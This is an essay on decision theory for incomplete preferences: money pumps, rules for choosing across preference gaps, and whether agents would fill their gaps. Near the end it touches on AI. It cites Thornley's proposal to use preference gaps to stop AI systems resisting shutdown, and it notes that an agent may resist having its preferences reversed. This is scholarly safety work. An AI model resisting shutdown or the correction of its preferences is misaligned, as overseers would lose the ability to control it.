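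Hare's boxes are evidence against Competitiveness and the rules built on it, but not against having gaps, since prospectism handles the boxes without filling any gap between careers. The holidays and the two-person lotteries are a more serious problem for a defender of gaps, who has to give something up, while a complete ranking can keep negative dominance along with independence and, at least in finite cases, the Pareto principle. Lederman counts his puzzle as some evidence for completeness, but not strong evidence. If neither holiday is better for someone, and she knows this, he doubts that anyone could give her a reason to form a preference. He also suggests that betterness among gambles may be a different relation from betterness among outcomes, just as people can agree on the value of a stack of dollar bills but disagree on the value of a casino bet.

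Requiring only that a completion exists leaves an agent free to obey negative dominance in all of these cases. An agent that obeys it and has no preference between the toss and M can still have completions that satisfy independence, all of which rank the toss above M. But the agent cannot also make every forced comparison, so anyone who requires agents to accept those comparisons has to give up negative dominance for gambles.

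## Whether gaps let an agent be led into a loss, trade by trade

Suppose an agent holds A+, which is law plus a dollar. A trader offers to swap A+ for the clarinet, B, and if the agent accepts, offers to swap B for plain law, A. The agent has a preference gap between A+ and B and another between B and A, so its preferences rule out neither swap. If it makes both, it ends with A, although it prefers A+ and could have kept it by doing nothing.

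Decision theorists call such a sequence a money pump. The trader can continue by offering the clarinet less a dollar, then law less a dollar, and so on. As long as the gap remains after equal cuts to both careers, every two swaps cost the agent another dollar.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) uses an example from John Broome. God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac on a mountain. Abraham cannot weigh submission to God against his son's life, so he may set out. At the foot of the mountain he still cannot weigh them, so he may turn back. But turning back is worse than never having set out, because the journey has damaged the trust between father and son.

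### Allowing a loss and forcing one

The pump against a strict cycle works differently, because at each step the agent prefers what she is buying. The tenant who prefers flat X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X starts in Z. She will pay a dollar to move to Y, another to move to X and a third to move back to Z, which leaves her in the same flat and three dollars poorer.

If she knows the offers in advance, she may be able to avoid this, but other sequences catch her even with foresight. Suppose she lives in X and knows that three offers are coming:

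1. She can pay a dollar to stay in X and end the matter.
2. If she refuses, she can move to Y and end the matter.
3. If she refuses again, she can move to Z or stay in X for nothing.

She would accept the third offer, because she prefers Z to X. If she refused the second offer, she would therefore end up with Z, so she would accept Y. If she refused the first, she would then end up with Y, and she prefers X less a dollar to Y. So she pays a dollar for a flat she could have kept for nothing.

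A money pump is forcing if the agent's preferences require it to go along at every step, and non-forcing if they allow it to go along at every step but also to refuse at one. The pump against gaps is non-forcing, because the agent can keep A+, or swap it for B and stop. The trader isn't guaranteed a profit either, since the agent may stop after that swap.

Strict preferences alone cannot force a loss on an agent unless they form a cycle. If strict preference compels every swap, the agent prefers each thing it receives to the thing it gave up. For the trades to end in a loss, it must also prefer the first thing it held to the last, and its preferences then form a cycle. Sami Petersen proves this as Proposition 1 of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). The result applies to agents that know what each option leads to, even if they don't look ahead.

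### Gustafsson's argument for completeness

In a 2022 book on money pumps, Johan Gustafsson accepts that the pump against gaps is non-forcing, and uses that pump to argue for a rule that makes a forcing pump possible. EJT summarises and disputes this argument in *There are no coherence theorems*. Applied to the two careers, Gustafsson's argument runs as follows.

1. Swapping A+ for B and then B for A is an irrational sequence, because the agent knowingly ends with less than it could have kept.
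2. If the agent's beliefs and preferences are rational, an irrational sequence must contain an irrational choice.
3. The swap of B for A is not irrational. A+ is no longer available, and the agent does not prefer B to A.
4. So if the agent makes both swaps, its mistake was to give up A+.
5. Whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent will in fact do later. So giving up A+ is a mistake even if the agent then stops at B.

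The conclusion is a precautionary rule that an agent should keep an option if giving it up would lead to a further choice in which the agent might, without acting against its preferences, take a worse version of that option. The rule forbids the first swap even when the agent is certain it would stop at B.

Precaution protects the agent from the original pump but exposes it to others. Suppose the agent holds law plus some savings, its gap survives a loss of two dollars on either side, and it knows that these offers are coming, each of which ends the matter if accepted:

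1. keep law and pay one dollar;
2. keep law and pay two dollars;
3. take the clarinet and pay nothing;
4. take the clarinet and pay one dollar.

If the agent reaches the fourth offer, it may accept or refuse. Precaution requires it to accept the third, because otherwise it might end with the clarinet less a dollar. At the second offer, the agent may then choose either law less two dollars or the clarinet. So precaution requires it to accept the first offer, because otherwise it might end with law less two dollars. The agent pays a dollar, although it could have kept law and all its savings by refusing all four offers.

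Gustafsson adds that preferences are irrational in every situation if they would force a loss on the agent in some possible situation. It follows that gaps are irrational. This doesn't contradict Petersen's proposition, because precaution, not strict preference alone, forces the agent into the loss.

The argument depends on step 3, which relies on an assumption Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability. It holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point, so the lost dollar is a sunk cost. Much depends on this assumption because, as EJT points out, Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are complete.

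Some philosophers reject step 1 instead. Brian Hedden, for example, seems to deny that the losing sequence is irrational. But an agent that cares about money and knowingly passes up a free dollar has done badly by its own standards, so most defenders of gaps look for a rule that prevents the loss.

### Remembering what was given up

EJT proposes that an agent never choose anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. An agent that has swapped A+ for B must then refuse A, because it prefers A+ to A. The rule also defeats the money pump built on precaution. An agent that has refused the clarinet won't later take the clarinet minus a dollar, so it can refuse all four offers without risk.

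A rule like this never makes the agent act against its preferences if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. This matters because a rule that did so would be hard to defend. Suppose the rule told the agent to stay with B when it preferred A to B. Since it also prefers A+ to A, it would prefer A+ to B. Both outcomes of giving up A+ would be worse than keeping it, so an agent with foresight would have kept it.

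John Wentworth has suggested a simpler rule, which is to trade only for something strictly better than what one holds. An agent that follows it keeps A+ and never enters the pump. But suppose the agent starts with A, and the trader offers B for A and then A+ for B. The agent refuses B because it doesn't prefer B to A, and so it misses a sure gain of a dollar. EJT's rule lets the agent make both swaps.

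### Keeping to a plan

An agent might instead decide at the outset which option to aim for and stick to it. Michael Bratman and Edward McClennen have argued that adopting a plan can change what it is rational to do later. Bratman thinks agents are under a general rational pressure to keep to a plan that has nothing wrong with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that such a planner would avoid Abraham's trouble. Bales and colleagues also suggest that agents with gaps may escape money pumps by keeping to plans or by taking their past decisions into account.

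Plans are controversial when they require someone to do what she would now rather not do. Under McClennen's theory, a person should drink a toxin that will make her ill for a day if she did well to plan on drinking it. An agent sacrifices much less by keeping to a plan across a gap, because it doesn't prefer to deviate. But the agent must have a plan, and Martin Peterson objects that it might make the first swap without expecting a second offer, and that taking A would still be irrational. EJT's rule handles this case because the agent need only remember that it gave up A+.

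### Choosing by a single completion

Brian Weatherson's caprice rule lets an agent make any sequence of choices that at least one completion of its preferences endorses throughout. A completion that endorses swapping A+ for B must rank B at least as high as A+, and one that endorses swapping B for A must rank A at least as high as B. By transitivity, a completion that endorsed both swaps would rank A at least as high as A+, which no completion does. So the rule lets the agent keep A+ or stop at B, but not make both swaps.

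The rule forbids some reasonable choices because they are not best on any completion of the agent's preferences. For example, it forbids the holidaymaker's mix of four sea days and four mountain days when both ten-day holidays are also on offer. Seamus Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, thinks a good theory should allow such compromises, which he calls determinately second best.

Seamus Bradley raises the same objection to two related views. Sarah Moss holds that deciding involves identifying with one completion, and J. R. G. Williams favours a view on which a choice makes the agent drop the completions that would have advised against it. On both views the agent's state of mind changes with each choice, and Bradley would prefer a theory that needs less change. The caprice rule avoids this objection because it constrains only what the agent does.

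### Strong maximality

The rules so far give little guidance on how to choose from a list of options when preferences have gaps. One common rule, maximality, lets an agent choose any option if it prefers no other available option to that one. Richard Bradley argues in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015) that this rule is too permissive when preferences are not transitive.

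In his example, a teacher knows only a range for each pupil's ability in each subject. She counts one pupil as better than another at a subject only if their ranges don't overlap.

| Pupil | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

A teacher ranks Ann above Bob because Ann is better at maths and not clearly worse at English. She ranks Bob and Carol level because each is better at one subject. She leaves Ann and Carol, who overlap in both subjects, unranked relative to each other. Transitivity would require her to rank Ann above Carol, but Richard Bradley thinks rationality does not. Her ranking can still be completed because it contains no cycle that includes a strict preference.

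Suppose she now has one prize to give. Maximality lets her give it to Ann or Carol, since she ranks nobody above either. But it rules out Bob, whom she ranks level with Carol. Strong maximality removes this oddity in steps:

1. Strike out every option that is worse than some other option. Bob goes, because Ann is better.
2. Strike out every option that is tied with one already struck out. Carol goes, because she is tied with Bob.
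3. Repeat step 2 until nothing more goes, and choose freely from what is left. Ann gets the prize.

Richard Bradley proves that, with finitely many alternatives, this procedure always leaves at least one option if and only if the preferences contain no strict cycle. He also proves that strong maximality and maximality agree whenever preferences are transitive. In the careers example, both rules eliminate A, because A+ is better, and leave A+ and B.

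### Adding a memory to the rule

Strong maximality alone doesn't protect the agent in the money pump. Once the agent has swapped A+ for B, only B and A are available. The agent has a preference gap between them, so strong maximality permits either.

Petersen's dynamic strong maximality applies the rule to plans and adds a second test. The agent first finds the plans that are strongly maximal among those still open to it. From these it removes any plan that was worse than another plan when both were open, and it may choose any of the rest. In the pump, the agent begins with three plans:

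| Plan | Outcome | Allowed at the start? | Allowed after the first swap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the first swap | A+ | Yes | No longer open |
| Swap once and stop | B | Yes | Yes |
| Swap twice | A | No, because A+ is better | No, because A+ was better |

Without the second test, the last entry in the table would be "Yes". The second test only narrows the choice among plans that strong maximality already permits, so the agent never has to act against its present preferences.

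### When Petersen's rule prevents losses

Petersen asks whether agents without strict cycles in their preferences ever end up with something worse than they could have had. He calls an agent unexploitable if no forcing pump works on it, and opportunistic if it also avoids the non-forcing ones, so that it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Whether an agent is opportunistic can depend on how it looks ahead, and he considers several approaches. A myopic agent considers only the choice in front of it. A naive agent starts on its favourite plan at each point and reconsiders at the next. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will do later and works backwards from there.

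| Proposition | Way of choosing | Rule | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Myopic | Strong maximality | Certainty | No forcing pump works |
| 2 | Naive | Dynamic strong maximality | Certainty | No loss |
| 3 | Naive | Dynamic strong maximality | Uncertainty, if the probability of an event doesn't depend on the agent's plans for afterwards | No loss |
| 4 | Sophisticated | Strong maximality | None that rescues the rule in general | Losses remain possible |
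| 5 | Sophisticated | Dynamic strong maximality | Certainty | No loss |
| 6 | Sophisticated | Dynamic strong maximality | Uncertainty, without the restriction in Proposition 3 | No loss |

Under uncertainty, "no loss" means that the agent never follows a plan that it liked less than another available plan, given the probabilities, though it can still end up worse off through bad luck.

Propositions 2 and 3 rest on a match between the agent's earlier and later views of a plan. If a plan is acceptable at the start, the rest of it stays acceptable as the agent carries it out, and if the rest of a plan is acceptable later, the whole plan was acceptable at the start. So under certainty, a naive agent can reach exactly the outcomes that were strongly maximal at the start, which in the pump are A+ and B.

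The restriction in Proposition 3 excludes cases such as one in which a predictor has already acted on a forecast of what the agent will do. It also applies to naive agents with complete preferences, so preference gaps are not the reason for it. Sophisticated choice needs no such restriction, but it is difficult to apply when the agent can't tell what it will choose at a later gap. Petersen uses a method from Wlodek Rabinowicz called splitting, in which the agent solves the whole problem once for each choice it might make at the gap and then compares the solutions. In the pump, neither solution ends in A. If the agent assumes it would end by taking A, it keeps A+. If it assumes it would stop at B, it may keep A+ or swap it for B.

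Proposition 4 shows that splitting is not enough with plain strong maximality. Suppose a traveller prefers Lisbon to Porto and Porto to Oslo, and has never compared Lisbon with Oslo. On Monday she can book Oslo or wait, and if she waits, she chooses between Lisbon and Porto on Tuesday. She predicts that she would choose Lisbon on Tuesday, so on Monday she compares only Oslo and Lisbon. She has no preference between them, so strong maximality lets her book Oslo, even though she could have had Porto, which she prefers to Oslo.

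Because of her prediction, the traveller dropped Porto from the comparison before it could rule out Oslo. Petersen attributes the negative result to this kind of local comparison and to the fact that an option can be strongly maximal in a short list but not in a longer one. Dynamic strong maximality keeps Porto in the comparison and so excludes Oslo. The traveller could also avoid the mistake by making the forced comparison, Lisbon over Oslo, on Monday. This gives an agent that chooses by working backwards a practical reason to make its forced comparisons, but not to fill open gaps.

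Petersen also considers resolute agents, which pick a plan at the start and carry it out whatever they later prefer. No proof is needed that these agents avoid being led into a loss, because they never follow a plan that was worse than another when they chose it.

These results are good evidence against the claim that gaps alone lead to losses, but avoiding losses is easy for an agent with few preferences. An agent with no preferences at all always avoids them, because it considers no outcome worse than another. The results for cases involving uncertainty also assume precise beliefs, so they do not cover gaps that come from unsettled probabilities. The agent must also know which choices are coming. If it keeps A without knowing that swapping to B would have led to an offer of A+, it misses out on a dollar, although Petersen points out that an agent indifferent between A and B could make the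 same mistake.

### Choosing by present preferences alone

Dynamic strong maximality and EJT's rule both violate Decision-Tree Separability. Suppose two agents have the same preferences, and each holds B and can swap it for A. One has just given up A+, and the other never had it. Both rules require the first to keep B but allow the second to keep it or swap. Elga objects to this kind of difference in connection with plans, asking in effect how rationality can demand more of one agent than of another with the same preferences and options.

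One could answer that the options are not the same, because A after giving up A+ differs from A without that history. Seamus Bradley rejects this answer because the two differ only in their past. His own answer uses Hedden's puzzle about two holidays. On Monday an agent puts $50 in either a box with safari tickets or a box with scuba tickets, and on Tuesday she takes one of the boxes. She can't compare the holidays, and adding $50 to either one doesn't change that. If she puts the money with the safari tickets and then takes the scuba tickets, she misses out on $50 she could have had with them.

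He thinks three attractive claims cannot all be true: preferences can have gaps, an agent may choose anything to which it prefers no alternative, and taking the box without the money is irrational. He rejects the second. On his view, an agent's preferences don't settle which options it may take when it has a gap, so something else must. He adopts a distinction between choosing for a reason and picking when no reason favors one option over another, as with identical tins of soup. Any way of picking a tin will do, but he argues that some ways of picking are better than others when there is a preference gap, and that the best way is to stay consistent with earlier choices.

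On this view, putting the money with the safari tickets commits her to taking them, even if she never formed a plan or thought about Tuesday, much as asserting something commits a speaker to its logical consequences. Her preferences remain incomplete, and Separability still applies to choosing but no longer to picking. But he leaves open whether picking the wrong box is irrational or only less favoured. If it is only less favoured, he has given up the second claim and weakened the third.

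A stronger complaint against planning comes from Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, who say that choosing against one's preferences to fulfil a plan seems "to defy the very notion of preference". This doesn't apply to an agent that refuses A, because the agent doesn't prefer A to B. The remaining complaint is that the agent's preferences alone don't determine what it should do, but anyone who accepts gaps already thinks so. An agent at a gap must decide by something other than preference, such as a coin toss, a habit or a memory, and using memory prevents a loss that a coin toss does not.

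Separability is most plausible as the claim that rationality depends only on the agent's present state of mind. A rule that depends on what the agent remembers can be consistent with that claim, because memories are part of that state. The two agents who hold B then have the same preferences but different memories. Under this rule, someone who falsely remembers giving up A+ would have to refuse A, while someone who has forgotten giving it up would be under no constraint.

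Gustafsson would reply that remembering the lost dollar gives the agent no reason to care about it now. That is true, but the agent can still have a reason to follow the rule, because the rule never makes it act against its preferences and saves it from sure losses. This seems a sufficient reply to the pump, and it means that someone with gaps has good reason to reject the assumption in step 3. Complete preferences do have an advantage, because an agent that ranks everything can ignore its past and still avoid the loss, while an agent with gaps has to keep a record of what it has turned down.

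For EJT, the weakness of step 3 matters most for predictions about AI. Some writers on AI risk have argued that a sufficiently advanced system will maximise expected utility, because otherwise it would be open to sure losses. Besides any claim about what is rational, that argument has to assume that advanced systems will ignore options they have passed up. But a system that could avoid losses by remembering those options has an obvious reason to take them into account.

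It is less clear how long the record should last. Someone who gave up law plus a dollar at twenty may get the chance of plain law at forty, and refusing it over a dollar would be odd. Seamus Bradley suggests that commitments may fade with time, or give way when a person truly reconsiders. A shorter memory allows more losses, but with a longer one, more of the agent's old choices restrict its new ones, so some people suspect that an agent following such a rule would gradually come to behave as if it had no gaps.

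## Whether an agent that can rewrite its preferences would fill the gaps

An agent that can rewrite its own preferences need not wait for its past choices to gradually fill the gaps. If it expected to do better, by its current preferences, with a complete ranking, it could adopt one. John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that a complete ranking would serve it better. Wentworth had earlier defended systems with gaps, which he described as committees of utility maximisers that nobody can exploit. He credits the AI researcher Nate Soares with changing his mind.

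### A contract about pizza

In their example, John and David have to share a pizza and give the toppings these utilities:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

As a pair, they prefer one topping to another only if both do. So they prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but have a preference gap between anchovy and each of the other two. The two careers follow the same pattern, with pepperoni as law plus a dollar, mushroom as plain law and anchovy as the clarinet. Sometimes someone offers to swap their pizza for a randomly chosen one. They accept only if both prefer the new pizza, since otherwise one of them vetoes the trade.

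To see where the gain comes from, suppose John and David start with mushroom or anchovy, with equal probability, and then get a single offer. If they have mushroom, they can swap it for anchovy, which John vetoes. If they have anchovy, they can swap it for pepperoni, which David vetoes. Either man could agree in advance to waive his veto.

| Who waives his veto | What they eat | John's expected utility | David's expected utility |
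|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Mushroom or anchovy, half each | 1.5 | 2 |
| John only | Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| David only | Mushroom or pepperoni, half each | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Both | Anchovy or pepperoni, half each | 2 | 2.5 |

Neither man would waive his veto alone, because he would lose half a unit of utility. If both waive their vetoes, each gains half a unit. They still eat anchovy half the time, and the rest of the time they eat pepperoni instead of mushroom. By signing such a contract, the pair in effect adopts a complete ranking, with sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

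### Balancing the two concessions

The contract works here because each man makes his concession equally often. Suppose instead that they start with anchovy three times out of four. If both waived their vetoes, they would eat pepperoni three quarters of the time, and David's expected utility would fall from 2.5 to 2.25.

Wentworth and Lorell solve this by having a random draw settle which vetoes the men give up when they sign. Here John always gives up his, and David gives up his with probability ⅓. The chance that mushroom becomes anchovy is then ¼, and the chance that anchovy becomes pepperoni is ¾ × ⅓ = ¼. The chance of anchovy therefore stays at ¾, and a ¼ chance of pepperoni replaces the ¼ chance of mushroom. John's expected utility rises from 1.25 to 1.5 and David's from 2.5 to 2.75.

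Such probabilities always exist. Raising the probability that John gives up his veto increases the amount of anchovy they eat, and raising David's reduces it. Suppose both are certain to give up their vetoes. If they would then eat less anchovy than before, lowering David's probability can restore the original amount. If they would eat more, lowering John's can.

The balanced contract does not depend on how we scale the two men's utilities. Multiplying all of David's utilities by ten changes nothing, because the contract only moves probability from mushroom to pepperoni, and both men prefer pepperoni. A single agent with the same gaps can also see the gain, as long as it respects stochastic dominance, the principle that a gamble is better if it offers the same chances of better outcomes. The argument is therefore much stronger than one that relies on bargaining between parts of a mind.

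The draw may leave a gap open. In the last example, David keeps his veto two times out of three, and the pair then prefers both anchovy and pepperoni to mushroom but has no preference between the two. Wentworth and Lorell accept this result. What they call strong incompleteness is the case in which one option has gaps with both members of a ranked pair, as anchovy did with pepperoni and mushroom. Where this pattern is absent, a lack of preference works like a tie:

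1. Suppose the agent has no preference between X and Y, and none between Y and Z. It can't prefer X to Z or Z to X, because Y would then have gaps with both members of a ranked pair.
2. The options therefore fall into groups, with no preferences inside any group.
3. By the same reasoning, if the agent prefers one member of a group to one member of another, it prefers every member of the first group to every member of the second.
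4. Numbering the groups from worst to best gives a utility function.

The dollar test checks for exactly the pattern that makes incompleteness strong, so any gap that remains after adding a dollar to one side counts as strong once the sweetened option is on the list.

Wentworth and Lorell conclude from these two results that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable. An agent that has them can keep finding commitments that improve its prospects by its own standards until its preferences amount to a utility function. They leave open which utility function it ends up with, which is a bargaining problem that may end without agreement.

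Wentworth and Lorell apply the same reasoning to financial markets, where the discussion began. Most economists deny that a single utility function can summarise the preferences of a real market. If those economists are right, Wentworth and Lorell say, traders could gain from contracts they have not signed, and somebody could earn a share of the gains by arranging the contracts.

### What the argument assumes

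The contract improves on a policy of refusing every swap across a gap. Economists call a similar policy "inertia". *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) describes Bewley's model, in which the agent has a default option and gives it up if and only if it prefers the alternative.

Elliott Thornley, who posts as EJT, replied that an agent with gaps doesn't have to behave like this. Suppose the pair has mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and they know that someone will later offer pepperoni, but only in exchange for anchovy. Under the veto rule they keep the mushroom. The caprice rule permits any sequence of choices in which every choice is best under the same completion of their preferences. Under that rule they may end with anchovy or pepperoni but not with mushroom, since pepperoni is better and they can get it. This is the result the contract was meant to achieve. In the discussion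 of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen likewise says the argument goes wrong by assuming an agent that looks only one step ahead and sticks to a default.

The caprice rule only helps an agent that looks ahead, but Thornley thinks a short-sighted agent has no reason to change its preferences either. If it keeps mushroom without knowing that pepperoni would have followed, it has made a mistake only in the sense that not buying a winning lottery ticket is a mistake. Since it never learns what it missed, the loss doesn't lead it to change its preferences.

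Wentworth and Lorell had called it weird that their agents are short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when they sign contracts. They answer that the combination is realistic when something else sets the preferences beforehand, such as a designer, evolution or the training process of an AI system. Thornley accepts this, but it shows only that a far-sighted designer may have reason to fill a short-sighted agent's gaps, not that an agent would fill its own. A designer who wanted the gaps for some other purpose could also leave them in.

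The argument also assumes that both men expect the same offers. Suppose John thinks they will start with mushroom three times out of four, and David thinks the same of anchovy. Each then expects to usually be the one who concedes. John gains from a contract only if David's probability of giving up his veto is more than one and a half times John's, and David gains only if John's is more than one and a half times David's, so no contract benefits both. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance between people who disagree in this way might rescue the argument, but they do not work this out.

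A pizza may also be valuable because it can be traded for another. If many vegetarians want to swap sausage for mushroom, the pair should accept mushroom, which both men dislike, in order to trade it for sausage. Mushroom then loses value as time runs out or as they learn that there are fewer vegetarians than they thought. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a contract would have to commit the pair to a policy that responds to new information, and that committing to fixed preferences may be a mistake.

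Thornley adds that filling a gap helps only if some offers are likelier than others. Suppose an agent must choose law or the clarinet. There is a ½ chance that choosing the clarinet will later let it swap for law plus a dollar. Otherwise, choosing law will later let it swap for the clarinet plus a dollar. The agent misses out if the other choice would have let it get the same career plus a dollar. If it chooses law with probability p, it misses out with probability ½p + ½(1 − p), which is ½ whatever p is. So it gains nothing by settling in advance which career it prefers. If the probabilities of the two offers were 0.6 and 0.4 respectively, always choosing the clarinet would cut the chance of missing out to 0.4, and the agent could cut it further only by knowing which offer was coming.

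This example does not refute Wentworth and Lorell's claim that some commitment would help, because it concerns only the opening choice. Suppose the agent takes each career half the time and would refuse any later swap. If it committed to accepting whichever swap came along, it would exchange a quarter chance of law for a quarter chance of law plus a dollar, and likewise for the clarinet.

### A plan to swap, or a preference for swapping

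John and David gain by making two particular swaps, and the gain does not depend on how they would respond to any other offer. An agent with the same gaps could therefore get the full gain by planning to accept both swaps. In the case with equal starting chances, refusing both swaps is worse than accepting both on each man's utilities, so Petersen's rule for choosing among plans, dynamic strong maximality, excludes the plan of refusing both. None of the other three plans in the table is worse than any other plan, so the agent may adopt any of them.

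The agent has to choose a plan before it knows which pizza it will get, and then keep to it. Once it has mushroom, it can no longer get pepperoni, and it has no preference between keeping the mushroom and taking anchovy. If it decided only then, it might refuse the anchovy. Had it started with anchovy, it might have refused pepperoni in the same way. Neither refusal goes against its preferences, but refusing in both cases is the one plan it should have ruled out. Remembering what it has turned down doesn't help, because at that point it has not turned anything down.

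Two people need someone who can enforce their contract, because John would rather break it when the mushroom arrives. Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice treats a single person who carries out a plan as cooperating with her own later selves. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) calls whether people are psychologically able to do this a fundamental problem, though it also notes that a person's successive selves share some interests and cannot hide their intentions from one another. The difficulty is smallest for a single agent with a gap, because it has no preference for keeping the mushroom and so its preferences give it no reason to abandon the plan.

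Adopting a preference commits an agent to more than adopting a plan does, because the preference also applies to choices the plan doesn't cover. Suppose that next week someone offers a straight choice between mushroom and anchovy, with no draw and no later swaps. An agent that has adopted a preference for anchovy over mushroom has to take the anchovy, while one that has only adopted the plan may take either. The first agent would also give up at least a little to get anchovy instead of mushroom, which the second may refuse to do. When Wentworth and Lorell say that the commitments might be better described as policies, they come close to conceding that a plan is enough.

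This answers the claim that an agent must fill its gaps to avoid waste, but it gives the agent no reason to keep them. An agent that prefers X to Y has a motive to resist having that preference reversed, because it would then choose Y, which it now regards as worse. If it instead has a gap between X and Y, coming to prefer X would lead it only to choices it does not mind. Thornley calls this a serious limitation for anyone who wants an agent's gaps to last. Wentworth observes that in all of Thornley's examples the agent is at best indifferent between keeping its gaps and filling them. Thornley mentions Tim L. Williamson's argument that filling a gap leads the agent to choose among other options in ways it now regards as bad, but found the short version unconvincing.

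If the agent's preferences favor neither filling the gaps nor keeping them, practical difficulties may decide whether it fills them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which endorses Thornley's and Petersen's replies, cites a result by Camara (2022) that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can compute in a reasonable time choices that obey the axioms of rationality. An agent with such a utility function might adopt a complete ranking and still be unable to act on it. Keeping the gaps can also be difficult, since the agent has to make plans and keep track of them.

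### Offers that come by chance

Another participant in the discussion argued that an agent facing many uncertain offers must complete its preferences in advance. Suppose the agent has law and can swap it for the clarinet. If it swaps, there is an even chance that it will then be offered law plus a dollar for the clarinet. The agent can end with something better than law if the offer comes, and otherwise it has the clarinet, which is no worse than law. The participant concludes that keeping law is a mistake, so the agent must treat the clarinet as the better choice from the start.

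The argument relies on comparing the options state by state, and Thornley replies that an agent should compare them as gambles. On the scores he uses for a similar choice, law scores 0 for love and 10 for money, law with slightly better pay scores 0 and 11, and the clarinet scores 10 and 0. The agent gives love any weight between 0.4 and 0.6, and money the rest. Swapping is an even gamble between the clarinet and the better-paid law job, which averages 5 for love and 5.5 for money.

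| Weight on love | Keep law | Swap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6 | 5.3 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 5.2 |

The agent has a gap between keeping law and swapping, so it may do either.

He adds that the state-by-state standard leads to cycles, as it did with Francis and Gustafsson's three gambles. The critic later devised a case in which the agent would pay to fill its gap in advance, but withdrew it after realising that an agent following the caprice rule would never take the path on which the loss occurred. He came to think the rule makes rewriting one's preferences pointless, but suspected that an agent following it would be impossible to tell apart from one with complete preferences.

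The suspicion has a good mathematical basis. Suppose an agent ranks gambles by a finite set of utility functions, foresees every offer and can randomise among finitely many plans. If it prefers no other plan to the one it picks, then that plan maximises some weighted average of the functions. In the pizza case, let John's utility have weight w and David's 1 − w. Swapping mushroom for anchovy raises the average if w is below ⅔, and swapping anchovy for pepperoni raises it if w is above ⅓. At least one swap therefore raises the average whatever the weight, so refusing both is never the best plan.

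Chance offers therefore make an agent that plans well pick a good plan in advance, and it will act on the offers it foresees as if it had a complete ranking. The critic's argument establishes only this. The agent could have picked a different plan, which would have matched a different complete ranking, and it still has no preference between the two plans.

### Do safe choices fill the gaps anyway?

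Wentworth made a related objection to the caprice rule. Once the agent chooses across a gap, the rule makes it respect that choice and everything the choice implies. He compared the agent to a program that puts off a calculation until it needs the answer, and suggested that the agent was completing its preferences all along. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern. Thornley agreed that the restrictions build up, but said they amount to a complete ranking only after the agent has faced a wide enough range of choices, which may take a very long time or never happen.

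Petersen and Eric Chen reply in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* with a distinction they take from Richard Bradley, between the choices an agent's preferences permit, those they require, and the one it makes. For example, a mule may be unable to compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water that lies in a different direction. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but this shows only that it picked the hay, not that it prefers hay to water.

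Petersen gives an example in which the permitted choices don't match any single ranking. Suppose an agent will sign two one-year contracts. For one year it can choose either law or the clarinet plus a dollar, and for the other either law plus a dollar or the clarinet. It doesn't care about the order of the years.

| One year | Other year | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Law plus a dollar | Yes |
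| Clarinet plus a dollar | Law plus a dollar | Yes |
| Clarinet plus a dollar | Clarinet | Yes |
| Law | Clarinet | No, because the agent could have had both careers with a dollar added to each |

Each permitted pair fits some completion, but no completion allows all three. One that did would have to tie law with the clarinet plus a dollar, and the clarinet with law plus a dollar, which would put law above law plus a dollar. Someone who models the agent as having a complete ranking will therefore wrongly rule out something the agent might do.

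Wentworth objected that the agent picks a plan at the outset and from then on behaves as if it had the complete preferences that fit the plan, so Petersen's proposal "frontloads all the trammelling". He had in mind Thornley's proposal to use preference gaps to keep AI systems from resisting shutdown, which depends on what the system does, however many other plans its preferences would have allowed. Petersen answered that the set of permitted plans has not shrunk. The agent might pick differently if offered the same choice again, and it would not mind if someone changed the odds between the plans it regards as acceptable.

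Both are partly right. Picking a plan doesn't give the agent a preference, and a fresh choice can reveal the difference, so its gaps remain. But the gaps don't restrain it while it carries out the plan. Foresight can even require it to swap between options it has no preference between, such as law and the clarinet. If it has law and knows that it can swap to the clarinet and then to law plus a dollar, it has to make the first swap. Petersen and Chen acknowledge that their case about foreseen choices is a conceptual argument, not a theorem.

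Petersen does prove theorems about choices the agent did not foresee, assuming that no chance events intervene. If the later offers involve only options the agent already knew about, its earlier choices never reduce its freedom to choose among the options it found acceptable at the start. New options can reduce that freedom. For example, an agent that has turned down law for the clarinet must refuse a surprise offer of law minus a dollar.

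He shows that such restrictions have a limit. We can sort all the options into classes so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. All the law jobs, at different salaries, might form one class and all the clarinet jobs another. However many choices the agent has made, it remains free to pick the best option in any class over the best options in the others. So with two classes at least one gap always remains, and with ten classes at least ten options stay open.

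The sorting works only if comparability is transitive, and for many gaps it isn't. A dollar doesn't settle the choice between law and the clarinet, but a million dollars might. If the agent prefers the clarinet plus a million to law, it can compare that option with both law and the plain clarinet, but it still can't compare law with the plain clarinet. Comparability isn't transitive in the pizza example either, because John and David both rank sausage above everything else. Petersen's limit therefore protects gaps that no improvement on either side can close, which is the kind Thornley's proposal requires. The theorem guarantees nothing about gaps that a large enough raise would close, and whether the agent stays free to choose either way in those cases depends on which offers it gets.

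## Experiments on people and on AI systems

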